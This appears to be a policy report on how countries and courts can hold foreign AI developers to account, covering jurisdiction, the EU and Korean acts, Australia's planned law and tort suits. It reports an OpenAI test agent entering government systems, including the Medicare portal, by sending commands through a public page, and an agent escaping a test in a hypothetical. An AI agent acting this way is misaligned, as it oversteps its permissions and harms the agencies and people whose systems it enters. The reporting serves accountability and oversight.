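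Governments disliked the result for shipping and later agreed by treaty that only the ship's flag state or the sailor's own country may prosecute after such a collision. Lawyers also doubt the Court's wider view that states may legislate as they like unless a rule forbids it. A state that regulates conduct abroad now usually justifies doing so by one of five connections.

The most common ground for jurisdiction is territory, which includes foreign conduct with substantial effects inside the country. American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this ground since 1945, and in 2017 the EU's highest court accepted a version limited to effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. The protective principle covers threats to the state itself, such as forging its currency.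 A state may also claim jurisdiction because the victim is one of its nationals, mostly in terrorism cases. Under universal jurisdiction, any state can prosecute piracy, genocide and a few other crimes.

A connection to the affected country may not be enough to justify binding a foreign developer. The American Restatement of 1987 also required laws that reach abroad to be reasonable, judged by the strength of the link, the importance of the rule, what people could fairly expect, and the risk of conflict with another country's law. Its 2018 successor treats this test mainly as a guide for American courts reading American statutes, so it is uncertain whether international law requires it. Countries have a practical reason to apply it anyway, because if fifty of them each insisted on two weeks of their own tests before a release, one after another, a developer would wait nearly two years.

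*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested a way around this for a planned British law. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and act directly in an emergency. Britain has yet to pass such a law. The proposal also needs foreign regulators that can give those assurances, and California's SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for anyone to certify.

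### API services, downloads and intrusions

The five grounds fit the channels of harm unevenly.

| Ground | API service | Open-weight download | Agent's intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory and effects | Strong if the developer serves users in the country | Strong if the developer offers the model there; otherwise depends on the effects | Strong, because the computers are there |
| Nationality of the developer | Covers only a local subsidiary | Covers only a local subsidiary | Covers only a local subsidiary |
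| Protection of the state | Only for grave threats to the state | Only for grave threats to the state | Plausible for sensitive government systems |
| Nationality of the victim | Disputed outside serious crime | Disputed outside serious crime | Might help if citizens' data is on servers abroad |
| Universal jurisdiction | No | No | No |

A developer that sells Australians access to its model does business in Australia, so Australia may set conditions on that business even if the servers are in Texas. Australia has an equally good claim to jurisdiction when an AI agent enters an Australian database, because the effect occurs on Australian machines, much as the collision in the *Lotus* case took effect on the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt*.

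Australia would find it harder to justify binding a developer that uploads weights to a public website, because the developer may have done nothing directed at Australia in particular. If the model can attack company networks, harm in Australia is foreseeable, but so is harm in every other country, and relying on foreseeability would subject the developer to a great many legal systems over a single upload. A ban on uploading the file would also stop people in other countries from downloading it. Australia could more easily defend a duty to test the model and share the results, because that would interfere less with other countries' choices.

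These grounds concern the power to legislate. To enforce its law without the home state's help, a country needs something within its territory to act on. It can fine a local subsidiary, block a service, order app stores to remove a product, or refuse a permit. A company with nothing in the country may leave a fine unpaid. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and state statutes on recognising foreign money judgments generally exclude fines.

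A country can most easily bind a foreign developer that provides its model through an API, because it can threaten to close its market. For downloadable models, blocking the download site does little once copies are circulating. An AI agent can act in a country where its developer has no customers, staff or bank account, so that country may have a strong right to legislate but no means of making the developer comply.

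### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union has gone furthest in binding foreign developers. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can do so by selling access through an API or by offering the weights for download, even for free, as part of its business. Another clause covers AI systems whose output people use in the Union. If a firm in Delhi uses an AI tool to screen job applicants for a Paris bank, the tool falls under the Act even though it never leaves India. That clause applies to AI systems, not to models alone, so it does not by itself cover a developer that kept its model off the European market.

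A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. This is fair to the developer, but it won't stop a criminal in the EU from ignoring the licence and downloading the model.

A developer from outside the European Union must appoint an authorised representative there before placing its model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. The representative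 gives officials an address and files in Europe, but the developer is liable for any fines.

#### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders.

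The Commission also published a code of practice in 2025 that sets out how developers can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

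#### Harm outside the Union

The Act's definition of systemic risk requires "a significant impact on the Union market", and developers must assess such risks "at Union level". An engineered pandemic would meet that test wherever it began. An attack that shut down hospitals only in Kenya probably would not, even if the developer sold the model all over Europe. The definition of a serious incident is wider, because it includes a person's death without specifying where. As the Act is worded, a developer might have to report a death in Kenya to Brussels even though it never had to assess the risk of one.

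California's law is weaker than the EU's, but it counts foreign deaths more clearly. This may make little difference to testing, because a developer that checks whether its model can attack a hospital network learns the same thing about French and Kenyan hospitals. But it matters when the developer decides whether to release the model. If only African hospitals still run the vulnerable software, the EU's definition gives the developer little reason to hold the model back.

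#### Harm before a model reaches the market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer in California tests an agent it has never offered to Europeans, and the agent enters a French database, the Act's duties do not apply to that test on its plain wording. French law against hacking would cover the database, but prosecutors would normally have to show that somebody intended the intrusion.

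There are two partial ways around the exclusion. If the agent runs on a model already on the European market, the developer has continuing duties for that model. If the developer later sells the tested model in Europe, it must also assess the risks that arose during development. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so officials could then ask what happened in the test. Neither route helps France if the developer never sells the model in Europe. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary research, which endangers nobody outside the laboratory, but not for tests of agents with internet access.

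#### Fines, and Washington's objections

The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million. The Commission may also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall cannot retrieve copies of published weights.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer under the Act by early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began. The best indication of what would follow such a fine comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under that law. Less than three weeks later the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and on four campaigners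 against online abuse and disinformation.

Vice-President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A country's legal right to fine a company is less useful if such retaliation may cost the country more than the fine.

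### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar design but far weaker penalties. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, which is close to a pure effects test. A large foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if, for instance, it has a million Korean users a day. Developers of the most powerful systems, such as those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents and submit the results to the science ministry.

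The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too small to make a leading developer delay a release, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act might still influence companies that care about their standing with Korean officials and customers, and the duty to submit risk assessments could give the ministry information it would otherwise lack.

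Korea's act does not require a developer to have placed a product on the market, so it fits an intrusion by an AI agent better than the EU's Act does. However, Schwab and colleagues found that it names no catastrophic danger, such as loss of control or AI help with biological weapons, and refers instead to broader subjects such as critical infrastructure and public health.

### The Medicare breach

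Australia is the first country to plan a law after a foreign developer's agent broke into its government's systems. Information Age reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia.

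OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the material retrieved, which conflicts with the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

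OpenAI's agents entered at least four government sites, including the Medicare portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI agent had also accessed a research database of the state's crime statistics bureau.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company sent its warning on 10 September, 29 days later, to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. The agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later and began checking it after the weekend. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute.

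OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow, and a law aimed at developers would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline from 12 August, its warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The government would still have needed someone to read it. Australia could solve that problem on its own by giving developers a single national contact who responds day and night.

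A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in early October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that he repeated the company's apology and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. On 12 October the committee recommended in a letter to Albanese that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

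### Australia's plans

Albanese announced the government's response on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would test the models. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

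Australia's announcement was firmer than the official advice behind it. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, but the recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only to "consider" a mandatory duty with deadlines. Another was that officials explore changes to criminal law. The government did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check whether its findings support the measures.

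The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) that these do not change the law either.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to leading AI companies "that want to operate in Australia". If the bill adopts that wording, it will have the same gap as the EU's Act, because it won't cover a company that sells nothing in Australia, even if an agent acting for that company enters a portal in Canberra. A clause based on effects, like the one Caputo and colleagues proposed for Britain, would close the gap in the rule, but enforcement would still be difficult.

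#### Reporting incidents

A duty to report is a small burden for developers, and OpenAI has accepted it in principle, but it is hard to detect when a company stays silent. Services Australia apparently did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI told it, and a regulator cannot punish a company for failing to report something that nobody else has seen.

Australia could encourage honest incident reporting by limiting how officials may use the reports. The government's review suggested exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The parliamentary committee proposed barring regulators from using a compulsory report to impose penalties, while letting them investigate independently. Such protection helps victims learn of an intrusion sooner, but it may also let a careless developer avoid a fine by reporting the incident. A sensible version would protect the report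 but still punish a developer that ignored an earlier warning about the same fault.

Evidence held abroad is a further obstacle. *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a digest from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, told a committee it can apply for international production orders, which may help it get data from overseas AI companies. These orders rest on an agreement with the United States, so Australia still depends on the consent of the developer's home country.

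#### A regulator with penalties

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. Fines based on turnover partly address this problem. In November, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks and sets fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $1 billion.

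Collecting a fine from a foreign company is harder than setting one that is large enough. Australia's best leverage may be the companies' plans to build data centres there, because a developer that wants to operate such a site for decades will probably pay a fine. OpenAI has a partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has one for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland that needs approval from the state and the federal foreign investment board. Both projects were still waiting for clearance in September.

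Australia has no such leverage over Moonshot or any other developer without plans there. The leverage also weakens once the buildings are finished, unless the licence contains continuing safety conditions. The committee's idea of making early access to models a condition of training in Australia has a similar limit, because a company can train its model elsewhere.

#### Independent checks

Evaluators in Canberra can easily test a public API, but such tests would have revealed little about an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards. Examining such agents requires access to the laboratory's systems. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" and suggests that companies training offshore could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

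Australian inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco without permission. The regulator could instead make access a condition of doing business in Australia, and let American or British evaluators carry out the inspections. Caputo and colleagues describe this kind of reliance on foreign assurances. It would spare developers repeated inspections, provided the foreign evaluators share their results and examine dangers to Australia as carefully as dangers to their own countries.

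#### A "failure to prevent" offence

A company would commit the proposed offence if a model it is responsible for developing "engages in harmful conduct" and the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

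Such an offence would fill a gap in Australian law. The country's computer crime laws already cover conduct abroad with results in Australia, so OpenAI's location probably did not protect it. The main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access, and the agent is not a legal person. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Bot Mutiny cites a report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it.

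Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company's precautions were unreasonable, and Edison notes that the government has not said how much knowledge or negligence the offence would require. Weil's dispute with Woodward and Rogoyski over OpenAI's July accident shows how hard it can be to judge whether precautions were reasonable. If Weil is right that even careful developers will have accidents, many intrusions would lead to no conviction.

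An Australian court could try the company's local subsidiary, but the subsidiary may have had nothing to do with the test. The court could also summon the American parent. If the parent ignored the summons or the fine, Australia would again have to rely on seizing local assets and closing its market. Extradition would not help much, since it applies to people, not companies, and normally only for conduct that both countries treat as a crime. The offence may have more effect inside a company, by giving its lawyers a reason to ask for written proof that somebody had isolated the next test.

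The American government may resist all four measures. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its charges on platforms that carry news had already angered the Trump administration, and officials in Washington called its planned duty of care "censorship", according to The Straits Times. A rule about agents breaking into government databases is much harder to call censorship, so Australia has a better chance of American cooperation if it keeps that rule separate from its regulation of online platforms.

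### How countries responded to Grok

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began generating sexualised images of real people who had not consented, including children, at a rate of thousands an hour. Users uploaded a photograph and told Grok to undress the person in it. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments responded.

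Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided X's offices in Paris, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. The attorney general of California, the company's home state, ordered it to stop, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

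These countries quickly used most of the tools available against a foreign developer. xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in places where they are illegal. Just Security considers the global response a failure because users elsewhere could still make the images, and says Ofcom's jurisdiction "ended at the English Channel". That is right about enforcement, but Britain's Online Safety Act applies to foreign services with enough British users and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom could therefore make demands of xAI, but it could not protect people targeted by users in other countries.

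A block based on the user's location stops only users within a country, but people there can also be harmed by users elsewhere. If somebody in a country without such a law uploads a photograph of a woman in Manchester, a block on users in Britain does not protect her. The same problem arises with the GTG-1002 hackers, who used Claude against organisations in several countries. To prevent such harms, an affected country needs the company to change the service everywhere, and a company can refuse, as xAI did.

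### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Schwab and colleagues looked at what such countries had adopted by 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched the official sources of the European Union and nineteen countries, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Britain. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on one of these subjects. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

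Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The 136 provisions on testing were especially weak, as 90 let organisations assess themselves and only six were binding. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated, but the body of the study includes Article 30 of the Korean act as a second such duty. That article requires companies to make an effort to have certain high-impact systems certified, so the abstract is probably closer to the practical effect.

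Many governments, including those of Britain, Canada, Japan, India and Australia, have built institutes that can test models. None of these institutes can order a developer to change a model after a bad result. The European AI Office is the only testing body in the sample with that power. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya drafted bills with stricter duties for developers, but none had passed.

The 22 per cent figure reflects how governments write about AI more than how well they protect people. The researchers generally counted each section of a document as one provision, so guidance lowers the percentage even when the law stays the same. If a country had ten sections, all binding, it would score 100 per cent. Publishing forty sections of advice would lower its score to 20 per cent.

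The study also records only what the rules require on paper, not whether anyone obeys or enforces them. An expert told the researchers that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some non-binding texts may have more force than the coding suggests. The researchers left out defence and national security, chose the countries deliberately instead of at random, and relied partly on AI-assisted translation. They based their framework partly on the EU's Act, which helps explain why the EU covers it best. Even so, the study counted only six binding provisions on testing, so the coding would have to contain a great many errors for the actual system to be strong.

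### Whether EU rules spread to other countries

Smaller countries might not need strong laws of their own if developers applied the EU's rules everywhere. This happened to some extent with the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for collecting, storing and processing data, and then had little reason to maintain systems with weaker protections for people outside the EU.

Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI is different because a company can divide its compliance by market. It can offer the same model everywhere, with full risk assessments and disclosures for Europeans and the minimum for everyone else. Running both costs little because the model, the expensive part, is already built. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the whole model, and that because a separate model for each market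 would cost too much, the code becomes the worldwide standard for the companies that sign it.

They disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, where the EU may require changes to the model itself. A developer will apply a European safeguard everywhere if that costs less than offering a separate European version. Suppose the safeguard would lose a developer $15 million a year in sales outside Europe. If a separate version costs $50 million a year, the developer will apply the safeguard to everyone. If a $1 million location filter can limit the safeguard to European users, the developer will use the filter instead, roughly as xAI did with Grok.

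By that test, several of the duties that matter most for catastrophic harm would spread beyond Europe. A developer that secures a model's weights for Europeans also secures them for Kenyans, because the weights are the same file. Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model for every user, and so does repairing the weights after a test. But incident reports, customer checks and API filters are easy to limit to Europe. A developer can also test a model once and still release it earlier in countries that do not ask for the results.

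Iradukunda's argument has two further limits. If a developer keeps a product out of the EU, as Meta did with about a quarter of its releases, the European rule changes nothing elsewhere. The code also resembles safety policies that several leading developers had already published. Where it requires only what they were already doing, people in other countries gain little from its spread, though a binding rule may stop a developer from dropping the practice later.

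Leicht, who wants these countries to concentrate on how people use AI at home, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In his view, rules from countries without leading developers never did much to constrain advanced AI development and are now counterproductive. Europe has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, enforcement against the largest developers is politically fragile, and the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. Earlier technology rules could spread because few politicians paid attention to them, but that is no longer true.

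He is right that power matters more than legal grounds, and the visa bans support his view of American politics. The delays are weaker evidence, since they mostly affect the rules for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. His alternative also does little about agents and attackers from abroad. Rules for Australian users would not have stopped the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because no Australian had chosen to use it. Australia could have repaired the portal, and it should, but only OpenAI could have kept the agent inside its test.

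## Who pays when the victims are abroad

A country that cannot make a foreign developer take precautions may hope its people can at least make the developer pay for harm afterwards. If they could do so reliably, developers would have a reason to take care wherever their models do harm, and separate safety duties might be unnecessary. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider how far American tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, could do this. They think it is a useful supplement to regulation but a poor substitute for it. Victims abroad face more obstacles than Americans do.

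### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer in country A is testing an AI agent with internet access. The agent leaves the test environment, enters a hospital's network in country B and deletes files that the intensive care unit needs. Twelve patients die, and their families want compensation. The developer sells nothing in B and has no office there.

#### Choosing a court

The families can sue in B, where the deaths happened, but the developer's money and records are in A. If they sue in A, the court may refuse to hear them. Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, judges in the United States and some other countries can decline a case they have the power to hear if another country's court is clearly more suitable.

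After the Bhopal gas leak, the Indian government took over the victims' claims and sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York, arguing that Indian courts could not cope with a case of that size. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India, where most of the witnesses and documents were, on condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority. India then claimed more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Officials eventually recognised more than half a million victims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each before interest.

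British judges were more willing to hear foreign victims in *Vedanta v Lungowe*. Some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a local mining company and its English parent, Vedanta, alleging that a copper mine had polluted their water and land. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court agreed that Zambia was the natural place for a trial, but let the case go ahead in England because the villagers could not afford a trial in Zambia and few lawyers there could have handled it. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. Families from a poor country could use the same reasoning against a British developer, but most leading developers are American or Chinese.

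An AI case now raises the same issue. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account connected with the shooter in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. The shooter got around the ban with a second account. Families sued in California because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and British Columbia's law usually gives nothing to the family of a wrongfully killed child, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). One mother dropped a suit she had already started in Canada.

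OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia also sued in California. The province argues that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). India had a weaker argument in the Bhopal case because the ruined plant was in Bhopal. The families' hope of higher damages will help them less, because the US Supreme Court held in a 1981 case about a plane crash in Scotland that less generous law in the other country is normally no reason to keep a case.

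#### Choosing the law

A court in A may still apply B's law. Many countries start from the law of the place where the harm occurred, and American states use various tests, so a Californian judge could hear a Canadian claim and apply the Canadian cap. If B's law allowed $20,000 per death, the developer would owe $240,000 for all twelve patients. A developer that cared only about damages would then spend much less to prevent deaths in B than in A.

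Foreigners can no longer rely much on international law as an alternative basis for suing in American courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law, and human rights lawyers began using it against torturers in 1980 and later against companies. The Supreme Court restricted these claims in 2013, 2018 and 2021 (*Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute*, Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026).

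The last restriction came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs alleged that China used surveillance technology developed by Cisco to identify and persecute them for their religious beliefs. On 23 June 2026, six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms. The Court also held that a separate statute on torture does not cover people who merely help a torturer.

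David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had supported the plaintiffs in court, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). His concern applies directly to a developer that sells a government a model for finding dissidents. The hospital families lose little, though, because the no-harm rule binds states and could never have supported their claim against a company, and the Court did not restrict ordinary negligence claims.

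#### Duty and fault

To win a negligence claim, the families must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under American law, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This principle has no exception for foreigners. In 2024 they gave the example of a computer worm that a model writes during a test and that escapes the test environment. After the intrusions of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

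The duty mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, so it fits the twelve deaths better than the case of the agency whose files an AI agent only read. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. An agent breaking into a database would be an obvious example of such behavior.

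Victims have a harder time making a claim against a developer when the harm came through another company or a criminal. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. Patients who get dangerous advice can sue the local firm, but nobody knows whether they could also sue the American developer. When someone deliberately misuses a model, courts ask whether the developer should have foreseen it, and American states have answered that question differently for gun manufacturers. Courts may give an early answer for AI in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

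The developer holds most of the evidence of carelessness. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If a provincial government cannot get such records by asking, twelve families probably can't either. American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before trial, which is a good reason to sue there. Families who sue in B can ask an American federal court to order a company to produce evidence for the foreign case, though the judge may refuse.

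Ramakrishnan would also let plaintiffs reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Foreign victims would gain more from this rule than Americans, since they are farther from the evidence. But a court that applied B's law to the claim might not let the families use it.

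#### Causation

Causation may be easy to prove if the developer's logs show its agent deleting the hospital's files. It is much harder to prove when a criminal uses the model, because the criminal might have succeeded without it.

Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This rule can make a developer pay much too little or somewhat too much. Suppose 60 of every 100 attacks on hospitals would succeed with free tools, and a developer's model raises the number to 90. The model accounts for only 30 of the 90 successful attacks, so every victim would lose their case and the developer would pay nothing for the 30 extra attacks. If only 30 attacks would succeed with free tools, the model accounts for 60 of the 90, and every victim would win, including those whom the criminals would have harmed anyway.

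#### Collecting the money

If the families sue in B and win $50 million, they will need a court in A to enforce the judgment. Most American states enforce foreign judgments for compensation, so victims may be able to collect where a foreign regulator trying to collect a fine could not. These states make exceptions when the foreign court lacked authority over the defendant, the proceedings were unfair, or the judgment was obtained by fraud.

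The developer has never done business in B, so it could argue that B's court has no authority over it. The families would avoid that argument by suing in A. If a judge in A decides to dismiss the case so that it can be heard in B, they should ask the judge to require the developer to accept the authority of B's court, as Union Carbide had to accept the authority of India's courts.

In one of the largest foreign judgments ever, a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for oil pollution. But in 2014 a New York judge found that the plaintiffs' lead American lawyer had obtained the judgment through bribery and fraud. The judge barred its enforcement in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his decision.

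### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think advanced AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities and seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they no longer control. Existing law is therefore more likely to make a developer strictly liable for harm by an agent that escapes during a test than for harm someone does with published weights.

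If Weil is right that careful developers will still have accidents, a law that requires only reasonable care will often leave the families without compensation, and people in B will bear some of the harm from A's research. Under the strict liability he favours, the developer also has to consider whether a test is worth running.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a developer provides to others. In a hypothetical case, a model is worth $10 billion to the public, earns its developer $1 billion and does $2 billion of unavoidable harm. A strictly liable developer would not release it, even though releasing it would make the world $8 billion better off. The argument is good when the same people receive the benefits and suffer the harm. If the benefits go mostly to one country and the harm to another, the victims' families can fairly ask why they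 should bear the harm for other people's gains.

Liability of any kind may also discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to do both. Developers might report fewer intrusions if they had to pay compensation for each one they reported, and victims abroad, like the Indian organisations, often have no other way to learn of an intrusion.

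#### A model bill on catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from an American group that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals can be reached in one event or over any twelve-month period. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

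The bill would let victims sue directly. If several frontier developers were responsible, victims could collect full damages from any one of them. A developer that published model weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if someone else had altered the model. That would help victims of open-weight models, though developers could dispute whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

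The summary does not mention victims abroad. American courts normally presume that a statute applies only domestically unless legislators have indicated otherwise, so a legislature should add that the law applies wherever the harm occurs. The twelve deaths are also far below the threshold of 100. The families might instead rely on the disruption of critical infrastructure, but American federal law usually reserves the term "critical infrastructure" for systems vital to the United States.

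European Union countries must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer. But like the AI Act, the directive would not help people harmed by an AI agent that its developer was testing internally and had never put on the market.

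### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can sue on the public's behalf, so foreigners might benefit from a case they could not have brought themselves. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out on their own.

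The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. The complaint lists attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The mention of health information does not establish that Australian patients' records were accessed, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of such access.

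California is asking the court to stop the dangerous practices and impose penalties but, as the complaint's title indicates, is not seeking damages for anyone the agents harmed. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property acquired through unfair competition, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Services Australia lost no money to OpenAI when the agent entered its portal, so it would probably have nothing to reclaim.

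The state requests $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. The court might count many more violations, such as one for each customer misled by a false statement, but the penalties would still go to public funds in California.

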